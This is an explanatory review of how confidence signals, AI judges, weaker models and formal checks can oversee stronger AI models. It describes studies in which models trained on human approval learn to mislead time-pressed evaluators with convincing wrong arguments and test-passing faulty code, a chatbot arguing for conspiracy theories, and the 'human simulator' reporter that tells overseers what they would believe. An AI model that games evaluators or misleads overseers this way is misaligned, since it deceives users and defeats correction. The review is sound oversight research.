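| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

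Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' correctness barely improved. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so harder problems can't explain the increase. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had chosen between the two answers at random.

Evaluators were as careful with the trained model's output as with the original's. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests.

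The models' mistakes were harder to spot after training. Before training, a model might start an argument by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterward, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%.

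When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from rewarding what looked correct rather than from reinforcement learning itself. A probing method detected flawed programs nearly perfectly when they came from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance when they came from the models rewarded for looking correct.

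The main limitation of the finding is that evaluators had only three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The answer key came from people who had worked without a time limit, so unhurried readers could evidently find the right answers. But those people had not read the models' arguments, so the experiment doesn't show how well unhurried readers would resist them. It also didn't compare evaluators of different ability.

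### Labels, sources and corrections

If readers can't tell which answers are wrong, an interface could show them how confident the model is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested confidence indicators on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the possible answers were wrong. The wrong dosage answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

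Some participants saw a label, a speech bubble or a sentence that signalled high or low confidence, and others saw a confidence figure of 85% or 30%. Other participants saw only source icons or no indicator. The researchers paired the confidence signals with both right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence signal was no evidence that an answer was right.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, so people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who saw a confidence signal gave average ratings of 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low, so the signal affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

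The effect of displayed confidence on ratings did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A label can therefore help readers only if the model's confidence is informative, and a badly calibrated label will make some errors more believable. The average rating differed by only 0.15 points between answers labeled 85% and 30%, although a person who took those numbers at face value would have treated the answers very differently.

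One reason may be that people interpret such a figure differently. In interviews with eight users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, which would leave the user with nothing to check.

Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust or on the overall impression of the chatbot, while correctness had a very large one. This shows that people care about accuracy when they know whether an answer is right. In ordinary use, though, nobody tells them, and they have to act on their first impression.

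Trust also fell further on average after a high-confidence signal than after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. But the high-confidence signals had first raised trust, so at least part of the larger fall may only have returned people to the same level.

Checking an answer lowers trust more than seeing a warning does. Liao and Sundar showed some participants a small warning icon, gave others an optional verification button, and required others to click a button before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, McVerry reports, and nearly half of those with a choice did so. Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so the optional button could have less effect on everyone else.

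A later correction can also work when a chatbot has deliberately misled someone. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made its arguments for conspiracies much less persuasive, so their effect depended partly on the model being free to use falsehoods.

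### Do AI judges favour likely text?

A language model that rates responses doesn't get tired, but it has a probability for every text it reads, and it might prefer the texts it finds likely. One can write the odds that it picks answer A over answer B as:

log-odds of picking A = A's advantage in quality + b × ln(perplexity of B ÷ perplexity of A)

Perplexity is low when a text is likely, and b measures how much a text's likelihood affects a judge's choice, apart from its quality. Suppose answer A is right and should win 75% of the time on quality, but answer B is wrong and has half A's perplexity. An unbiased judge, with b at 0, picks A 75% of the time. That falls to 60% if b is 1 and 43% if b is 2.

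It is hard to estimate b because better answers may also be likelier. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and colleagues (2024) used human choices as a control. They grouped pairs of responses by difference in perplexity and compared how often AI judges and people preferred each response. Every AI judge's choices changed more with perplexity than people's did.

This suggests a preference for likely text beyond what quality explains, but human choices are an imperfect measure of quality. People favour assertive answers, and they may also vote less consistently than the AI judge. If quality alone would lead a careful judge to choose the likelier response 80% of the time, people who choose at random in half of the cases will pick it only 65% of the time. An AI judge that picked it 80% of the time would then look biased, even though it was only more consistent.

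*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) provides a comparison that doesn't depend on human votes. In one setting, the judge, M-Prometheus-14B, was always given a correct answer in Chinese and an incorrect one in English, so correctness couldn't explain why its preference varied between pairs. The preference still leaned towards the answer with lower perplexity, with a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 in this and the other mixed-language settings. Likelihood alone would account for only about 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same, so a preference for lower perplexity was not its only bias.

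Models often rate their own responses too highly, possibly because they favour likely text and tend to give their own writing a low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues found that perplexity affected verdicts in a similar way whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. If this explanation is right, a judge favours its own writing because the text is familiar, without needing to recognise it as its own.

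Later evidence shows that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine open models that judged responses against lists of criteria. Among the quarter of responses that each judge found most likely, the ratio measuring self-preference was 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no self-preference. Familiarity could therefore explain nearly all of the effect on the health questions, but not on the programming problems. Responses within the same quarter can still differ in perplexity, so this comparison doesn't fully control for familiarity.

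On programming, the judges' self-preference was stronger (1.88) for responses they correctly identified as their own. Using a judge from a different developer should remove this source of bias, but models trained on similar text may still assign high probability to the same wrong answers.

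## Can confidence be used to oversee a model stronger than its overseer?

The simplest form of confidence-based oversight accepts every answer above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. It works well if most wrong answers have low confidence. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, gives some evidence that they do. Models were right more than 90% of the time when they reported little uncertainty, and their accuracy fell steadily as the reported uncertainty rose. The paper suggests using these reports to decide which answers people should check first.

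The scheme catches an error only if the error falls below the threshold and the reviewer then recognises it:

errors that pass = errors × (1 − share below threshold × share recognised)

Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each answer the same 10,000 questions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors below the threshold | 800 | 60 |
| Share of these that reviewers recognise | 90% | 50% |
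| Errors caught | 720 | 30 |
| Errors that pass | 280 | 170 |
| Share of errors that pass | 28% | 85% |

Users of the stronger model see fewer wrong answers, but review now contributes very little. The figures could also mislead the overseer, who sees only the errors that reviewers catch. Those errors fall by 96%, while the errors that reviewers miss fall by only 39%.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on two guesses about the stronger model. The first is that most of its remaining errors have high confidence, as they would if they were as firmly fixed in the model as facts are, a possibility Yax and colleagues raised. There is also evidence against this guess, since Zenn and Geiping found that sequence probability was a better guide to correctness where models were more accurate. If 80% of the stronger model's errors fell below the threshold, as the weaker model's did, 120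 errors would pass, or 60%. The second guess is that reviewers find the stronger model's errors harder to recognise. If they still recognised 90% of the errors they saw, 146 would pass, or 73%. With both changes, 28% would pass again.

The comparison also assumes that all errors do equal harm and that people ask both models the same number of questions. The stronger model would do more harm in total if its undetected errors were on average more than 1.65 times as harmful as the weaker model's, or if people asked it more than about 16,500 questions because they trusted it more.

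Finally, the example assumes that reviewers never reject a right answer. Suppose 2,000 answers from each model fall below the threshold, and reviewers replace 2% of the right ones with wrong ones. For the weaker model, they spoil 24 right answers and catch 720 errors. For the stronger model, they spoil 39 and catch 30, so review does slightly more harm than good.

An overseer can look for confident errors by also reviewing a random sample of accepted answers. Of the 8,000 answers accepted from the stronger model, 140 are wrong, so a sample of 400 would contain about seven errors. Reviewers who recognise only half of them would find three or four, and so estimate the error rate at half its true value.

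### Calibration from easy questions to hard ones

To choose a threshold, an overseer needs answers already marked right or wrong, which show how often answers at each level of confidence are right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, sets aside 1,000 questions to fit a temperature, a number that rescales the model's confidence. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so an overseer who wants to catch more errors still has to raise the threshold and review more answers.

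Answers marked right or wrong are hardest to get for the hardest questions, so an overseer might try to recalibrate a model's confidence on easier ones. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested this with two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder GSMHard. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82% of GSM8K and 35% of GSMHard. Its confidence score was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. They recalibrated this score with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence to accuracy that never falls as confidence rises. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on GSMHard.

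| Source of the marked answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 0.622 | 0.298 |
| Same model, easier problems | 0.413 | 0.264 |
| Other model, harder problems | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| Same model, harder problems | 0.064 | 0.077 |

Fitting a calibration curve to marked answers on easier problems removed only a third of Llama's calibration error on the hard ones, probably because its original scores were close to 1 on both sets. On the easier problems, answers with such scores were right about 82% of the time, so the curve converts a score near 1 to a confidence of about 82%. Llama solves only 35% of the hard problems, so giving all of them a confidence of 82% would produce an error of 0.47, not far from the measured 0.413.

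Another model's answers to the harder problems worked much better, so problem difficulty seems to have mattered more here than which model gave the answers. But this did not hold on the easier problems, where applying Qwen's curve to Llama raised the ECE from 0.166 to 0.624.

Fifty marked answers were often enough for a large improvement, and the harder problems needed fewer than the easier ones because they exposed more confident errors. But the marked questions have to resemble the ones the overseer cares about. Ma and colleagues also tried a measure that switches off random parts of the model and records how much the probabilities of the answer tokens change. Its ECE for Llama on the harder problems was 0.152 without recalibration, but they had used 100 marked problems from the same set to choose how much of the model to switch off.

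*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* finds that models adjust their confidence too little for difficulty. Eleven models received a person's sex and the age the person had already reached. Each model guessed the age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true chance. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. An overseer who used a single confidence threshold would therefore accept too many hard answers and review too many easy ones. Models that reason before answering adjusted much better, with a correlation of 0.94 between confidence and the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the others. But the width of the range made the difficulty obvious in this test, and it often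 isn't obvious in other tasks.

Training can reduce the problem. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give one confidence figure before reasoning and another after. In models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, this gave a lower ECE than the best method that trains a single figure on two of three unfamiliar question sets. The paper still describes calibration on unfamiliar questions as challenging.

Overseers may also be able to use partial knowledge. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness isn't a heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such verdicts. For each multiple-choice question, the method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option whether it is right. Among the questions where the specialist says no, one counts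 how often the model avoided the rejected option. With K options:

accuracy = (K − 1) × share avoided − (K − 2)

If there are four options and the model avoids the rejected one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. At that accuracy, the method needs about 3.9 times as many verdicts as ordinary marking for an equally precise estimate. An overseer could check calibration without a full answer key by applying the method separately to answers at each level of confidence. The method estimates how many answers are wrong but doesn't identify them. It also requires questions with listed options and specialists who can reliably judge their own options.

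### Reviewers who know the model is usually right

Reviewers often have good reason to believe a strong model, which can make its errors harder to notice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a chatbot and answered again. They knew the chatbot was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

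After talking to the chatbot, participants were right 71% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its answer. They moved about half as far towards its answer when it was wrong as when it was right, but this was not enough for their own judgement to improve on always accepting it.

In the paper, the model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants ended up right on 72 of these (38%). Their overall score implies that they were wrong on about 103 of the 576 questions that the model got right. They therefore lost more right answers than they gained, much like the reviewers of the stronger model in the example above. Even the 72 overstates their skill as reviewers, because in 20 cases the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew contradictions out of the model, worked out the right answer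 by questioning it in different ways, or did both.

Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but brought no clear benefit overall. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments, but their stated probabilities were less accurate. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

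These results are less hopeful than those of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who continued past a single exchange were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models improve.

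### When a second model checks the first

A developer can replace the human reviewer with a second model and accept an answer when both models agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
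| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If the models' errors are independent, the error rate falls from 10% to 1.2% among answers they agree on. If they share errors, the rate falls only to 6.5%, even though the models agree more often and so appear more reliable. Models trained on similar text can easily share errors, including imitative falsehoods, which are false claims learned from that text.

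Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They found more overlap among more capable models. AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, which adds to the judges' bias toward likely text. The useful test of a second model is how often it is wrong on questions that the first gets wrong, and measuring this also requires answers marked right or wrong.

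Another arrangement lets a cheaper, weaker model do the work and calls in a stronger one when the weaker model seems likely to fail. Wang, Oh and colleagues (*LEASH*, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5 as the stronger model on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks that an AI agent carries out by looking at the screen and choosing actions. Their uncertainty score is high when the weaker model's activations look more like those from its past failures than those from its past successes.

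One of the four weak models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, completed 37.4% of the tasks alone. Using the score to choose 64% of the tasks to hand over to Opus raised this to 73.7%, about the same as using Opus for everything (72.9%), and cost 19% less. Handing over the same share at random gave 61.7%. The full system also included a manager model and extra checks on Opus, so the score was not responsible for the entire gain over random choice.

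The score was only moderately informative. For two of the weak models, its AUROC was 0.75 and 0.60 for predicting failure before a task began, and 0.61 and 0.58 for individual steps. The best measure based on output probabilities did worse on steps, at 0.49 and 0.54, which is close to guessing. Escalation is still useful even with this score because the stronger model usually succeeds and an unnecessary handover costs only money. The same score would be much less useful if the reviewer were a person who often missed errors or rejected right answers.

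*LEASH* also has the weak model monitor the strong one after the handover. Every three steps, the weak model works out what it would do next, and if its uncertainty is high, Opus has to reconsider its action with more reasoning. This happened on 31 tasks, of which the system completed 64.5%, compared with 48.4% without the monitoring. The difference is five tasks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of the intervention. But the weak model seemed to identify difficult tasks. Opus working alone completed 51.6% of these 31, compared with 74.5% of the handed-over tasks that the monitor didn't flag.

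The method assumes that what is hard for the weak model is also hard for the strong one, so it will miss problems that only the strong model has, and questions that both models get wrong but neither finds difficult. Wang and colleagues also note that the score predicts whether the weak model will fail, not whether the strong one would do better, so escalation may help little where both struggle. The method also can't escalate from the strongest available model, because there is no stronger one to use.

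### Letting a strong model overrule its teacher

An overseer can also use confidence during training, to decide when a model should follow its supervisor and when it should trust itself. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, began this line of work at OpenAI with small models standing in for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared this student with a copy of the large model trained on correct labels, which served as the ceiling:

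gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model can already do the task and needs the labels mainly to learn which task it is. Recovery was much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, the kind of judgement developers use in preference training.

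Adding a confidence loss raised the recovery on language tasks to nearly 80%. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives the formula, which in words is:

loss = (1 − γ) × mismatch with teacher's label + γ × mismatch with student's own top answer

The weight γ starts at zero and grows during training. Suppose the student gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher's label is "false". Training pulls the probability of "true" towards 0 when γ is zero, but when γ is 0.75, the two terms together pull it towards 0.75, so the student's prediction barely changes.

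The formula works the same way when the teacher is right and the student is confidently wrong. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so overruling the teacher helps only if the student is right in more than half of these cases. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the student overrules it on 20% of questions, the student's accuracy is 80% if it is right in three-quarters of the disagreements and 60% if it is right in only one-quarter. When the strong model has learned a popular error that its teacher has not, the confidence loss helps preserve that error.

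Later tests with open models found smaller benefits. The research group EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and saw students beat their teachers across 21 sets of language tasks. Of several changes it tried, only a version of the confidence loss seemed like it might improve results consistently. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the loss helped GPT-2 models slightly.

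In all of these experiments, the teacher labelled examples like those it was trained on. But human supervisors of a very capable model may have to judge work unlike anything they know. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and having it label distorted ones for a stronger student. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion.

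Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each. The student first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree, then adjusts the weights as it learns from the rest. The most accurate teacher usually ended up with the largest weight, although the student was never given the correct labels. On unfamiliar data, RAVEN did over 30% better than the best alternative in each of three areas, including text classification. But the first stage depends on the teachers' agreement, so an error they all share would enter the training when the student relies on them most.

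### A model that reports what people would believe

Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may have been too easy in one respect. A large model is unlikely to have learned how GPT-2 makes mistakes, so it may not be able to copy them well. But it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may predict human mistakes very accurately. A model supervised by humans might then learn to give the answers people would give, instead of the answers its own evidence supports.

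Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. After some plans, the camera will show the diamond in place even though it is gone. To predict that image correctly, the system must in some sense represent what really happened. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

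People can supply answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter learns from easy cases and the developers hope it will be honest about hard ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator reads the answer from the system's own representation of events. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator fits the labels better.

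The reporter's confidence would not reveal whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator. Suppose the system represents a 2% chance that the diamond is still there, while a person watching the video would be 95% sure of it. A direct translator would report 2%, and a human simulator would report 95%. The simulator's answer would pass a 90% threshold, and its confidence would be highest where a human reviewer would be most convinced. It would also appear well calibrated when tested on easy cases with marked answers.

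Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately strict standard, under which a training method fails if they can describe any realistic case where it goes wrong. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator, and they consider it plausible that translating what the system already represents is the more natural way to answer. Their argument is therefore strong evidence that correct answers on easy cases don't guarantee honesty on hard ones, but weak evidence about how often honesty would fail.

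One solution that the Alignment Research Center later collected was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer to every situation that looks the same on video. The center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would defeat this proposal. It picks at random among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video, using the internal state only as a source of random numbers, so its answers vary with that state but don't depend on what is true.

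### When confidence becomes the reward

If nobody can mark the answers, a developer might be tempted to reward a model for being confident. Korbak and colleagues' formula for the result of reward training shows what this does. If the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its original probability, then:

new P(answer) ∝ old P(answer) × exp(ln old P(answer) ÷ β) = old P(answer)^(1 + 1/β)

Raising probabilities to a power has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so training makes likely answers more likely without adding information about which answers are true. When β is 0.2, the power is 6, so a 60% to 40% split between two answers becomes 92% to 8%.

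Accuracy can still improve. Suppose a model splits its probability 60–40 between two answers to every question, and its top answer is right on 70% of questions. Training then raises its confidence in the top answer from 60% to 92%. Because the model now gives that answer more often, the share of sampled answers that are right rises from 54% to 67%. But the top answer is still right on only 70% of questions, and where it is wrong, the chance of getting the right answer has dropped from 40% to 8%. If the top answer had been right on only 30% of questions, the same training would have lowered accuracy from 46% to 33%.

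Training a model on its own likely answers should help where its most likely answer is usually right, which may be why Zenn and Geiping got mixed results. It also creates a problem for oversight, because an answer that used to have 60% confidence, and would have gone to review, now passes a 90% threshold. Rewarding the model for the confidence it states, without checking whether the answer is correct, would be worse still, since it could earn the maximum reward by always writing "100%". The confidence loss used by Burns and colleagues avoids the most extreme outcome by keeping some weight on the teacher's labels.

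### Checks that do not depend on likelihood

The results of some checks don't depend on how probable an answer is or how convincing it sounds, so these checks can find confident errors, which a threshold can't. Suppose such a check applies to half of the stronger model's answers in the opening example and detects 80% of the errors among them, whatever the model's confidence in them. It would find about 68 of the 170 errors that had passed, more than twice the 30 that reviewers caught.

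An overseer can test whether a computer program returns the right output for a given input, even when the code is too complicated for the overseer to read. But tests are only as good as the cases they cover, as Wen and colleagues' experiment with simple tests showed. Tests are better evidence if they cover unusual inputs and the model doesn't encounter them in training.

A formal proof checker such as Lean covers every case at once. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so a strange-looking proof passes as easily as a familiar one. The user doesn't need to understand the proof, but does need to check that the formal statement means what they intended. This works for mathematics and for software with a precise specification. It can't establish whether a drug is safe or a historical claim is true, because those facts don't follow from logical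 rules.

People can check claims about the future against what happens, so scoring a model's forecasts of rain, equipment failures or election results takes no expert judgement. But the outcome may come too late to inform a decision that can't be reversed. People also often see the outcome only for the option they chose, so a bank that follows a model's advice to refuse a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. And in cases like the missing diamond, the recorded outcome may be wrong.

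All of these checks also produce marked answers that an overseer can use to recalibrate a model's confidence. But those answers come from tasks that can be checked in these ways, and the results on easy and hard mathematics give little reason to expect the calibration to carry over to tasks that can't.

When a question has no objective test, a weaker model may still help by criticising an answer instead of judging it. A critic can point out a missing condition or a case that needs checking without knowing the right answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model gave an answer, a weaker model criticised it, and the strong model then revised it.

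| Task | Strong model alone | After the weaker model's critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The strong model improved on AIME even though the critic could solve only 40% of the problems itself, but the gain was just two problems out of 60. The gain on GPQA was also small. The critique helped most clearly on IFEval, where a weaker model can check an answer against the instructions one by one. Some of the improvement may also come from giving the strong model a second attempt, since the experiment didn't test how well it revised its answers without a critique.

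Bad critiques can make a strong model less accurate. When Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the chance that at least one of four attempts at a GPQA question was right fell to 68.2%, compared with 74.8% with no critique. The strong model therefore still has to select which criticisms to use. Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on the critiques, keeping only those that led to a correct revised answer. This filter works only on questions with known answers.
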